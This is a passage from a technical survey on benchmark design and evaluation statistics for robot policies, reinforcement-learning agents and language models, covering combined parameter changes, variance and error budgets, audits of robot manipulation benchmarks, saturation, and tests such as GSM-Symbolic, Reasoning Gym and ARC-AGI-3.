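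Even a correct total can hide large differences between parameters. *Leap-VLA* (2026) scored 69.2% overall, almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6%. But it scored 68.4% with a new starting position, compared with OpenVLA-OFT's 31.9%, and only 53.5% in changed light, compared with 88.7%. *X-World* likewise scored about 41 points higher than OpenVLA-OFT for starting positions but 16 points lower under noise.

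Small differences between published totals mean little. *DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) repeated its evaluation with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.43 points around a total of 72.6%. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained its own version of ABot-M0 on LIBERO and obtained 80.0%, close to the 80.5% in *CogACT2*. The scores for individual kinds of change differed more (65.7% against 60.4% for the camera, and 60.8% against 67.9% for the starting position). *RoboSeed* also points out that one episode per variant cannot show whether a policy would succeed in that variant again. Some papers run only part of the benchmark. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used a 15% sample (1,506 variants), which is enough for a rough total but leaves only a few hundred episodes for each kind of change.

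The benchmark's difficulty levels are also out of date. Fei and colleagues graded each variant by how many of four 2025 models solved it, so level 5 contains the variants that none of them solved. Leap-VLA solved 53.3% of those. A level defined by physical settings, such as camera angle, would keep its meaning as models improve.

### Combining single changes with sampled combinations

A benchmark with many parameters needs single changes to explain failures and combinations to find interactions. The designer can test both on the same frozen policies. That avoids the noise that separate training runs added to KAGE-Bench, and each extra setting then costs only test episodes. For ten parameters with five values each, the design might look like this:

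| Part of the test | Settings | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Default and single changes | 41 settings, 100 episodes each | 4,100 |
| Covering array for pairs | About 40 settings, 100 episodes each | 4,000 |
| Random combinations with 2, 3, 5 or 10 changed parameters | 1,000 contexts for each number | 4,000 |

At one second per episode, this takes about 3.4 hours for one policy, or 17 hours for five policies from separate training runs. With 100 episodes, the standard error can reach five percentage points, so the first two parts will reveal only large drops. The designer can then run more episodes on the settings that look suspicious.

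The random combinations show how the score changes as more parameters change together. For each number, the designer picks at random which parameters to change, gives each a random non-default value and leaves the rest at their defaults. The single changes provide a prediction for every combination. If s₀ is the success rate at the default and sᵢ the rate with only change i, the prediction for a set of changes is

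s₀ × Π (sᵢ / s₀).

Such a prediction is needed because the score will usually fall even if the changes don't interact. If each of ten changes alone removes 5% of the successes, the rule predicts that all ten together will leave 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An observed 58% would be close to this prediction, while 35% would suggest that the changes interact. The covering array results can then be searched for the pairs responsible.

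Using the same layouts throughout makes comparisons more precise. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* compared two policies on identical variants. Among the variants that changed the camera, the new policy alone succeeded in 71 and the older one alone in 9. These paired results are much clearer evidence of a difference than two separate averages from so small a sample.

The same tests can measure the effect of varying more parameters in training. The designer trains separate groups of policies with one, two, four and eight parameters varying, and tests them all on the same contexts. The order in which parameters are added matters, because if light is always last, the effect of adding an eighth parameter can't be distinguished from the effect of varying light. The designer can avoid this by adding the parameters in several random orders. It also helps to train each group twice, once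 with a fixed number of training contexts and once with a number that grows with the number of parameters, to separate the effect of more variety from that of sparser data.

The designer runs an adaptive search last, with a separate budget, and reports its results separately. If a failure recurs with fresh seeds, the designer can add it to a permanent set of hard cases. This set is scored separately from the random combinations to keep their average unbiased.

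## Scoring results and checking the benchmark itself

A test produces thousands of episode results, which the designer has to reduce to a few comparable numbers. Any single summary leaves out information, so a benchmark usually needs more than one.

### Returns, success rates and limits

Within one environment, the mean return is enough to rank policies. Across environments, it gives the most weight to those with the largest rewards. In Procgen's hard mode, an excellent player averages about 35 points in starpilot but can never score more than 10 in CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues therefore rescale the average return R in each game to

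R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min).

R_min is the score of a policy trained with the screen hidden. In 11 games, R_max is the highest possible score, which is easy to work out. In three others, the researchers generated many levels and averaged the highest reward available in each. For starpilot and fruitbot, they used PPO's score after 8 billion training steps, when it played close to perfectly. R_min and R_max differ between modes, so a return of 20 in starpilot normalises to 0.55 in hard mode but 0.28 in easy mode.

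Some Procgen papers divide a method's score by PPO's instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that a few games can dominate the average of these ratios. Suppose PPO scores 0.5 in one game and 10 in another. A method that scores one point more than PPO in each game has ratios of 3 and 1.1. Their average is about 2, which wrongly suggests that the method doubled PPO's performance in general.

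Success rates may not be directly comparable between robots, because the rate that perfect performance would achieve can differ. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compares 14 ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. An episode succeeds if the robot never falls and ends at least a set distance from its starting point. But the robots are also commanded to turn, so one that follows its commands perfectly may end up close to where it began. A robot that did so would end far enough away on about 62% of levels for Spot and 95% for Barkour. A success rate of 60% would therefore be nearly perfect for Spot but mediocre for Barkour.

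The same benchmark also reports a limit for each terrain feature, which is the largest value at which the robot still succeeds half the time when the ground is otherwise flat. With the best training method, the Go1 robot's limit for upward steps was 4.1 cm. For another robot, W01-TEK, nearly every method reached the end of the tested range on rough ground and downhill slopes, so those ranges were too narrow to distinguish the methods.

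### The worst tenth of contexts

Two policies can have the same mean and very different weaknesses, as in this invented example.

| Policy | Success in its worst tenth of contexts | Success in the other nine tenths | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 80% |
| B | 8% | 88% | 80% |

Policy B is the better choice only if its users can recognise and avoid the contexts where it fails.

To measure how a policy performs on its worst levels, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, generate 10,000 solvable levels and run the policy ten times in each. They then rerun it on the levels with the lowest success rates and report only the results of the second run. In a simulated robot navigation task, several training methods had similar averages over all levels, but a method that concentrated on levels the agent solved only sometimes did better than the others on the worst levels.

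The second run is necessary because some levels get low scores only by chance. Gilewicz and colleagues give the example of 2,000 levels that all have a true success rate of 0.5, with four episodes in each. About 6% of the levels will have no successes and 25% will have exactly one, so the apparent worst quarter averages 0.19. Ranking the levels on one set of episodes and scoring them on another removes this bias but leaves a smaller bias in the opposite direction, because a noisy ranking misses some of the levels that really are the worst. Using more episodes for the ranking reduces this remaining bias.

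Impossible contexts would also spoil this score. If a tenth of the contexts were impossible, every policy would score zero in its worst tenth. Where no solver exists, reference policies can help identify the impossible contexts.

### Spending a test budget

With a fixed number of episodes, the designer can test many contexts once or a few contexts many times. For n randomly drawn contexts with m episodes in each, the variance of the mean score is

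V_between / n + V_within / (nm).

V_between measures how much the true success rate varies between contexts, and V_within measures how much results vary between episodes in the same context. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula for language models that answer each question several times.

Suppose the overall success rate is 0.7, V_between is 0.04, V_within is 0.17 and the budget is 1,000 episodes.

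| Contexts | Episodes in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 50 | 4.7 points |

With only 20 contexts, even an unlimited number of episodes would leave an error of 4.5 points. So when new contexts take almost no extra effort to generate, as in simulation, running one episode in each gives the most precise mean for a given total number of episodes. Repeats are still useful for finding the worst contexts.

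On a real robot, someone may have to move the table and the camera for each new context. If setting up a context takes as long as running c episodes, the most efficient number of repeats per context is about √(c × V_within / V_between). With c = 10 and the variances above, this is between six and seven.

The formula also assumes the contexts are independent. A thousand contexts made from 20 room layouts, each under 50 kinds of lighting, may contain little more information than 20 contexts if the layout mostly determines success. Miller found this problem in a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44, while allowing for the shared passages gave 1.34.

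If the list of tasks is fixed, repeat runs can be limited to the tasks whose results vary most. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by GPT-6, used 42 tasks and repeated only the 23 with the most variable scores. This took 111 episodes and gave a steadier overall score than running every task three times, which takes 126. Repeated tasks received no extra weight in the average.

An evaluator can also choose contexts during the test. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) varied object position, table height and camera viewpoint. After a few random trials, a statistical model predicted the score in every untested context and estimated the uncertainty in its predictions. Each later trial used the context expected to reduce that uncertainty the most. With a budget of 100 trials, this typically saved 20 to 40 trials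 compared with random testing. Unlike the search for failures described earlier, this method aims to map performance across all contexts. But the chosen contexts are not a random sample, so the evaluator should average the model's predictions over all contexts, not just the observed scores.

### Comparing two policies

Testing two policies on the same contexts makes the comparison more precise to the extent that the same contexts are hard for both. In the example above, suppose that both policies have the same variances and that each context raises or lowers both success rates by the same amount. The standard error of the difference is then as follows.

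| Design for each policy | Separate contexts | Shared contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 contexts, 1 episode each | 2.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 contexts, 50 episodes each | 6.6 points | 1.8 points |

Real policies agree less closely than this, so the benefit is usually smaller. To obtain it, the evaluator subtracts one policy's score from the other's in each context and calculates the standard error from the differences. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) warns that correlations between policies can also increase the variance of the difference, as when one policy does well where the other does badly. The paired calculation accounts for that too. Alternatively, the same paper suggests recording the result of only one randomly chosen policy for each starting condition. This keeps the results independent, but with K policies, each has only about 1/K of the trials.

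### Variation between training runs

These errors all concern policies that have already finished training. A claim about a training method also has to allow for differences between runs, since the same method can produce a good policy from one random seed and a poor one from another. If r runs face the same n contexts, with m episodes in each, and find the same contexts hard, the variance of their average is

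V_run / r + V_between / n + V_within / (rnm).

Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 3 points and the designer tests five runs once in each of 1,000 contexts. With the other variances as before, the standard error is 1.6 points. Using 10,000 contexts would reduce it only to 1.4, while training 15 runs would reduce it to 1.1.

Training is expensive, so most papers report between 3 and 10 runs. Agarwal and colleagues examined the consequences by training five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drawing small subsets of the runs. The median score across games varied so much between subsets that comparing algorithms reliably could take 50 to 100 runs. They recommend several changes:

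- Report a confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap. A program redraws the runs with replacement, separately for each game, and recalculates the overall score. It repeats this many times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With only three runs, the interval is usually too narrow.
- Replace the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest.
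- Plot the share of runs that exceed each score, so readers can see the spread.
- Estimate the probability that one method beats another on a randomly chosen game.
- Publish the result of every run.

On Procgen, the fourth measure showed that several methods presented as improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the earlier method, and one had a 40% to 50% chance.

The interquartile mean is less suitable as the only score in a generalisation benchmark, because it leaves out the lowest quarter of scores, which may contain the failures the benchmark was meant to find. Cobbe and colleagues prefer the ordinary mean for Procgen, where outliers are not much of a concern because the normalised scores are bounded and the games are similarly difficult. Either average should appear alongside the worst-context score and the number of runs that failed to learn.

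Agarwal and colleagues also advise against sorting results into "significant" and "not significant", and the robot study by Gilewicz and colleagues shows why. It puts a method in the top group if its average is not significantly below the best one. On W01-TEK, where the best method averaged 91.2%, this rule included a method that averaged 70.3%, because its five runs differed enormously, but excluded one that reliably scored about 90%.

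### An audit of five robot benchmarks

Precise scores are of little use if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) audited five popular simulated benchmarks for robot arms: LIBERO, CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0. LIBERO appeared in the results of 79 preprints in March 2026.

They first tested whether a policy could score well without the abilities that a high score is meant to show. Their small network had 0.09 billion parameters, no language encoder and no earlier training on large robot datasets. It received a code identifying the task instead of an instruction. The table compares it with the best published results.

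| Benchmark | Small network | Best published |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, spatial tasks | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO, object tasks | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO, goal tasks | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |

A high score on LIBERO is therefore not evidence that a policy understands language, though the policy may still understand it. The small network's scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers saved several versions during training and reported the one that did best on the test. The final versions averaged 95.1% on LIBERO, compared with 97.6% for the reported ones. The benchmark has no separate validation set, so any other team could also choose versions by their test scores.

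The second check asked how many claimed records were larger than chance could explain. Most papers publish only a total, which often leaves the question open. Suppose an old policy succeeds in 480 of 500 trials and a new one in 486. If the new policy succeeded everywhere the old one did, it won six trials and lost none, which is significant at the 5% level. But if the two never failed in the same trial, the new policy won 20 and lost 14, which is not. Both cases produce the same totals. (A lead of one or two successes can never be significant in this test.)

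Jiang and colleagues worked out which claims would be significant whatever the individual results had been. Only 19.8% of record claims on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv met this standard, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The remaining claims may still be true, and the individual results would settle many of them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that readers also need these results to be published so they can tell whether a higher score reflects a real gain, a benchmark that has become too easy, or answers that have leaked into training data.

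The fourth check concerned training data. SimplerEnv simulates real robots, and policies tested on it are usually trained on recordings of those robots. But the rules allow any training data, so a high score doesn't necessarily show successful transfer from reality to simulation. Jiang and colleagues recorded 120 demonstrations inside the simulator for each of four tasks, moving objects only a few millimetres from their test positions. They then trained a separate policy with 22 million parameters for each task. Together, the four policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials. X-VLA, a policy about 40 times as large as each of these and with broad earlier training, had succeeded in 92.

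### Overfitting or weak generalisation

The third check was for overfitting to the benchmark. In CALVIN, a robot attempts chains of five tasks and is scored on how many it finishes. In training, the blocks can start anywhere within a range, but the standard test always uses the same starting positions. When Jiang and colleagues drew the test positions from the training range instead, all three policies they tested did worse.

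| Policy | Standard positions (of 5) | Redrawn positions (of 5) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 25% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 23% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 21% |

The policies had trained on the whole range of block positions, so the researchers attribute the drop to overfitting to the narrow set of conditions in the test. If the blocks had moved outside the training range, as conditions do in LIBERO-Plus, the drop could instead have reflected weak generalisation to unfamiliar conditions. Teams could cause such overfitting without training on the test, for example by repeatedly keeping whichever version of a policy scores best on it.

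The researchers also drew new test samples without widening the test conditions. On LIBERO, new starting states from the official generator changed scores by less than one percentage point. On CALVIN, new sequences of tasks changed scores by at most 0.11 tasks. So the policies had not memorised particular test cases, and testing only on fresh samples would have missed the problem.

The CALVIN scores may also have fallen because the redrawn positions were simply harder to reach or see, which would fit with the policies losing similar proportions of their scores. A reference policy trained and tuned for the redrawn positions would help separate the two explanations. The SimplerEnv results are harder to explain by difficulty alone, because different changes hurt different policies. Placing blocks on top of other blocks reduced X-VLA's success from 59.7% to 31.3% but left a weaker policy, CogACT-Base,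 almost unchanged (20.8% and 22.2%). Reversing the colours in the instruction cut CogACT-Base's success to 9.7%, while a third policy did about as well as before. Both kinds of change appear in the training data.

### A checklist for the designer

Designers can run most of these checks before publishing a benchmark and repeat them as policies improve.

| Check | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
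| Trivial baselines | Test random actions, one constant action, a policy that cannot see and a small policy given only a task code | Any of them scores close to the best policy |
| Fresh seeds | Draw new contexts from the same test generator | Scores fall on the new contexts |
| Redrawn contexts | Let values that are fixed in the test vary across their training ranges | A policy loses more than a reference policy does |
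| Disclosed training data | Require a list of all training data and its distance from the test contexts | Only policies trained close to the test score well |
| Episode results | Publish the outcome of every episode | A lead disappears in a paired comparison |
| Private contexts | Keep some test contexts secret | Public scores rise while private scores do not |

Repeating a test with the same seed does not always reproduce the same result. Jiang and colleagues ran one policy on two computers that differed only in their CPU. In one LIBERO task, a tiny numerical difference appeared in the simulator at the first step, reached the camera image at step 54, changed the robot's actions at step 58 and affected the outcome at step 88. The designer should therefore ask for scores from repeated runs to agree within statistical error, and for a record of the hardware and software used.

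### Private test contexts

With a public generator, secret seeds stop developers from training on the exact test contexts, but they can still train on millions of similar ones. Keeping the benchmark's reserved parameters secret makes the test stronger. The 2020 Procgen competition hid entire games. In the first round, Mohanty and colleagues gave one hidden game half the total weight, so a team could not do well by tuning its code to the three public games alone.

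Scores on a secret set still reveal information about it. If a team submits 100 equally good policies and each score has a standard error of 1.4 points, the highest score will be about 3.6 points too high on average. The Procgen organisers received 4,805 submissions during the competition. Organisers can limit the problem by restricting the number of submissions and using a separate secret set for the final ranking. Outsiders cannot inspect a secret set for mistakes, so it also helps to publish each set when a new one replaces it.

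Even a private benchmark stops separating policies once they improve enough. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated to some degree. Private benchmarks did not clearly last longer than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence about the value of secrecy.

### Extending a saturated benchmark

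Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the top models are bunched together at a low score, the benchmark has stagnated and may separate later models again. They measure how tightly the leading models are bunched with the index

S = exp(−(D / SE)²),

where D is the difference between the first and fifth scores and SE is its standard error. An index near 1 means that the leaders are too close to separate.

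The saturation index uses a standard error calculated as if a test with N questions had only √N, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results. If the top five scores run from 97% to 98% on 10,000 contexts, the index is 0.81, which is classed as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, the index is almost zero, because 10,000 contexts are enough to detect a one-point difference. A designer who can easily generate contexts should use the ordinary standard error and decide separately whether such a small difference matters.

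Language model researchers have often responded to saturation by writing a new benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that replacements take work to create and adopt, and that successive tests do not share a scale of difficulty. A benchmark with explicit parameters can avoid part of this problem. Gilewicz and colleagues describe each terrain by eight numbers, θ, and control its difficulty with a ninth, d:

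θ_d = θ_flat + d × (θ − θ_flat).

The difficulty setting d ranges from 0, where the ground is flat, to 1, where the terrain has its full slopes, steps and gaps. At d = 1, no training method exceeded 5% success on three of the robots, so the researchers used d = 0.25 for their main comparison. Once policies master the terrains at that setting, a later version of the benchmark can raise d on the same terrains.

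The following rules would keep old results comparable:

1. Announce in advance what will trigger an extension, such as three policies above 95%.
2. Keep the old contexts, simulator version and normalisation constants available under the old version number.
3. Widen ranges or add parameters in a new version, with defaults that reproduce the old environments.
4. Run several older policies of different strengths on both versions.
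5. Report the versions separately instead of averaging them.

The policies that run on both versions make it possible to put the two on one scale. Jiang and colleagues suggest item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, a policy with ability a succeeds in a context of difficulty b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Suppose the old contexts have difficulty 0 and the new ones difficulty 3. Policies with abilities of 3 and 4 succeed in 95% and 98% of the old contexts, so they look almost equal. In the new contexts, they succeed in 50% and 73%.

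The formula assumes that the same contexts are hard for every policy. This was not true of the robot policies tested on LIBERO-Plus, since some coped well with a moved camera and others with a new starting position. A benchmark that varies both would need to give each policy one ability score for camera changes and another for starting position.

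## Testing pretrained language models and agents with varied tasks

The methods described so far assume that the designer knows which contexts a policy trained in. Outsiders rarely know this about a large language model. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web, and then trains further on tasks its developer chooses, but few developers publish either set of data.

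### Unknown training data

Without a list of training contexts, a tester cannot be certain whether a question lies inside the training region, combines familiar values in a new way or lies outside the region altogether. Adding two nine-digit numbers might be extrapolation for one model but routine for another whose developer trained it on generated long sums. The tester also has no training score from which to calculate a generalisation gap.

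Another problem with public tests is that a model may have memorised their questions and answers from its training text. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, give this as one reason for adding newly generated games to a benchmark built largely from public ones.

Testers can still control how two versions of a test differ. The table lists four common substitutes for a known train-test split.

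| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What a drop may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn template | Names and numbers | Steps of the solution | Reliance on the original question, or harder numbers |
| Adjustable generator | Size or number of steps | Rules and answer format | The difficulty at which the model starts to fail |
| Changed rules | A rule that the model probably knows | Format and length of the task | Reliance on prior knowledge over the stated rule |
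| Private or fresh items | Every question | Type of question and, ideally, difficulty | Leaked questions, or tuning to the public ones |

A new question may still test only interpolation if the developer trained the model on thousands of similar ones.

### Redrawn names and numbers: GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test with redrawn questions. It uses templates made from 100 questions in GSM8K, a public set of primary-school arithmetic word problems. A simple template might read, "Someone has x boxes of y pencils each and gives away z pencils. How many pencils are left?" The answer is xy − z, so the generator must keep z no larger than xy.

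The researchers drew 50 versions of each template to make 50 test sets of 100 questions each, and tested 25 models. Most models scored lower on the redrawn questions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Gemma2-9B, a small model, fell from 87% to an average of 79%, and its scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the originals and the redrawn questions. The researchers argued that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

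Critics, including the statistician Desi Ivanova, objected that chance could explain much of this. If Gemma2-9B had a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error of its score on 100 questions would be 4.1 points, and its best and worst scores across 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points. The observed spread is therefore not evidence of unusual sensitivity to names and numbers.

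The lower averages are harder to dismiss because most of the 25 models scored lower on the redrawn questions, though this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Every model answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to be slightly easier than the average redraw, all the models would tend to show a drop. The critics also pointed out that the redrawn numbers tended to be larger than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder even when the steps are the same.

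The effect was much larger when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, such as a comment on the size of some of the fruit being counted. GPT-4o's score fell to 63%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from the mid-90s to 77%. These drops are too large to be explained by chance. However, a reader may reasonably assume that a remark in a maths problem is there for a reason, so testing people on the same questions would help show how much of the drop is a failure of reasoning.

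### Adjustable difficulty: Reasoning Gym

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) replaces fixed questions with more than 100 generators for areas such as arithmetic, logic, graphs and games. The generators are hybrids of the kind described earlier, with a seed and named settings. For example, in a chain of additions, the tester can set the number of terms and the number of digits in each. Every generator comes with a program that checks the answers.

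The best model tested, o3-mini, scored 63.5% at the harder settings. Models scored much higher at the easy settings in several areas, including code and graph problems. These results are now out of date, but the generators can still produce harder questions for newer models.

A model's score can drop at a harder setting even if the model has met nothing unfamiliar. Suppose a model does each addition correctly 99% of the time. It will get a sum of five terms right 96% of the time but a sum of 50 terms only 61% of the time, although both use the same skill. Testers can measure the error rate on short problems, use it to predict the score on long ones, and check whether the actual score is lower.

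Reasoning Gym is designed mainly for training models by reinforcement learning, so a model tested on it may already have been trained on the same types of puzzle.

### Right every time: Humanity's First Exam

By late 2026, the best models answered most easy questions correctly, so researchers at Google began to measure how consistently the models did so. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 text and image prompts from 20 categories. In one prompt, models see a group of coffee mugs and have to count those in front with no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Each family has an original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout.

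| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one success in the family | 100% |
| Consistently correct across the family | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the difference between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Even weak models could usually answer at least one question in a family, but they could not reliably answer all of them.

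Some of this fall comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. A family score below the single-try score is therefore no evidence that the variants are harder or that the model memorised the originals. To test for either, a tester would have to score repeats of one prompt separately from single tries at different prompts.

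The failure rates also depend on how the researchers chose the questions. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. This removed questions that were already too easy, but it means the exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the selection may also have slightly favoured OpenAI's later models.

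Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. This suggests that many of the remaining errors come from misreading the image, which more reasoning about the answer would not correct.

### Minimal pairs, changed rules and longer histories

An agent has to act on what it has already seen, so tests of agents can vary the history as well as the question. Li and colleagues studied "System One" models, which pick an action from a supplied list in a single pass without writing out their reasoning. In each of their benchmark's 19,663 test states, a model chooses an action and answers factual questions, such as what the agent is holding. They tested 17 fast systems, 14 of them System One models, and compared them with the reasoning model GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the correct action in 88% of the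 states, and the best fast system, Gemma-4-31B, did so in 81%.

They then changed one aspect of the states at a time. A minimal pair, for example, consists of two histories that differ only in the last observation. An edit is relevant if it changes the correct action and irrelevant otherwise. The table shows results for some of the stronger fast systems.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
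|---|---|---|
| Where the agent last saw an object | Rest of the household task | Systems changed their action in 71% to 96% of cases |
| An irrelevant detail | Rest of the household task | Systems kept their action in 89% to 97% |
| A field in a customer's record that matters | Company policy and rest of the record | Four systems changed their action in 22% to 57% |
| The rules of cooking, stated in the text | Type of game | Four systems followed the new rules in 90% to 99% |
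| Length of the history, with the search unfinished | Type of task | Clef fell from 91% to 55% beyond seven steps, and JEV from 72% to 48% |
| Up to 15 irrelevant steps after the key observation | Key observation and goal | No competent system lost more than three points |

The last two rows separate factors that usually increase together. A longer history puts more steps between an observation and the decision that depends on it, but that distance barely hurt performance. Li and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is keeping track of which places the agent has already searched. A test that varied only the total length could have made it look as if the models forget old observations.

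The customer-service results are the most surprising, because the same four systems answered every factual question about the edited records correctly but often still chose the old action. The original records come from τ²-bench, a public benchmark, so a model may have seen the old action in training. Making the same edits to records of newly invented customers would test that explanation.

The models did much better with the changed cooking rules, and they scored the same on games that the researchers later generated from new seeds. In this test at least, the models did not simply follow the usual recipes. Changing the rules was the same kind of check as moving the coin in CoinRun, because a habit that had always worked would now give the wrong result.

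### Varied settings and held-out categories: Learn from Move

*Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can work out how an unfamiliar computer interface responds. Its benchmark, LatentGUIWorld, has three tasks with two versions each, and 150 test episodes per version. In Drag, the agent moves a shape into a matching outline. In Ten-Choice, it looks behind ten identical icons for a given message. In Rotation, it turns part of an image until it lines up with the rest.

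The ordinary versions of Drag and Ten-Choice have a normal cursor. In the "egocentric" versions, the cursor stays in the centre while the view moves, and the sensitivity is hidden. If the shape is 120 pixels from its outline, the agent must command a 240-pixel movement at a sensitivity of 0.5, but an 80-pixel movement at 1.5. It can learn the sensitivity only by moving and watching what happens.

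Lu and colleagues list which features merely vary between episodes and which have categories or content that their own model never met in training.

| Task | Varies between episodes | Held out from training |
|---|---|---|
| Drag | Layout, appearance, sensitivity | Shape categories, in half of the episodes |
| Ten-Choice | Positions, messages, sensitivity | All the messages |
| Rotation | Starting angle, sensitivity, direction | All the background images |

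The categories from the earlier sections therefore still apply to the paper's own model, LatentLearner-9B. A new pentagon is an unseen value of an unordered parameter, while the sensitivities in Drag and Ten-Choice come from the ranges used in training, 0.5 to 0.8 and 1.2 to 1.5. For a commercial model with unknown training data, the same list shows only how the test episodes were built.

The table gives success rates in percent.

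| System | Drag, ordinary | Drag, egocentric | Ten-Choice, ordinary | Ten-Choice, egocentric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 56.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.3 |
| LatentLearner-9B, trained on demonstrations | 96.0 | 41.3 | 99.3 | 40.7 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning on each pair | 96.7 | 92.0 | 100.0 | 75.3 |

The small model serves as a reference policy because its success shows that the egocentric tasks are possible. It had trained on thousands of episodes of these tasks, so its lead over GPT-6 Astra in Drag does not show that it generalises better. GPT-6 Astra also struggled partly because it did not explore unprompted. When the researchers told it that the view was egocentric and that it should explore first, its successes in 50 episodes rose from 1 to 11 in Drag and from 28 to 41 in Ten-Choice.

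The egocentric versions change the viewpoint as well as hiding the sensitivity, so either change could cause the drop in scores. A version with the moving view and a fixed, stated sensitivity of 1 would separate the two effects. The published scores for Drag also combine familiar and held-out shapes, which hides the effect of the new categories. The researchers could report these scores separately and use the same generator to add sensitivities between 0.8 and 1.2, and above 1.5.

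### New rules in every game: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, gives an agent turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis from September 2026, the games rely only on basic knowledge that people share, and people can solve all of them. Human play therefore serves as the reference, where some other benchmarks use a specially trained policy.

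The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information carries over between turns. With the standard harness, only the notes the model saves carry over. Another version, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the medium setting, it scored 38.6% and 98.4%.

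OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the effect of retaining the model's reasoning and condensing the conversation. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A low score with the standard harness can therefore reflect lost memory more than an inability to learn new rules. The harness is another parameter when testing agents, and testers should hold it constant when comparing models and vary it when looking for the cause of a failure.

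TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) states that the model used a provider adapter. Tufa Labs won the year's open competition with 72.56%. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without internet access. The agent ran short experiments in each game and saved the rules it had confirmed in files, without being trained on the test games.

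These results show that current agents can learn the rules of unfamiliar games as they play, but not how different a game would have to be for the agents to fail. Developers have been able to study the public games since March, and the score does not measure how much the hidden games differ from them. The best system already scores 100%, so the benchmark also needs harder or more varied games to distinguish that system from its successors.

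### Memorised patterns or plain unreliability

When a small change to a question lowers a model's score, the model may have learned the original question, or a pattern close to it, and applied what it learned where it no longer fits. Or the model may be unreliable, in which case it would sometimes fail the original too. Testing each version once cannot distinguish these explanations.

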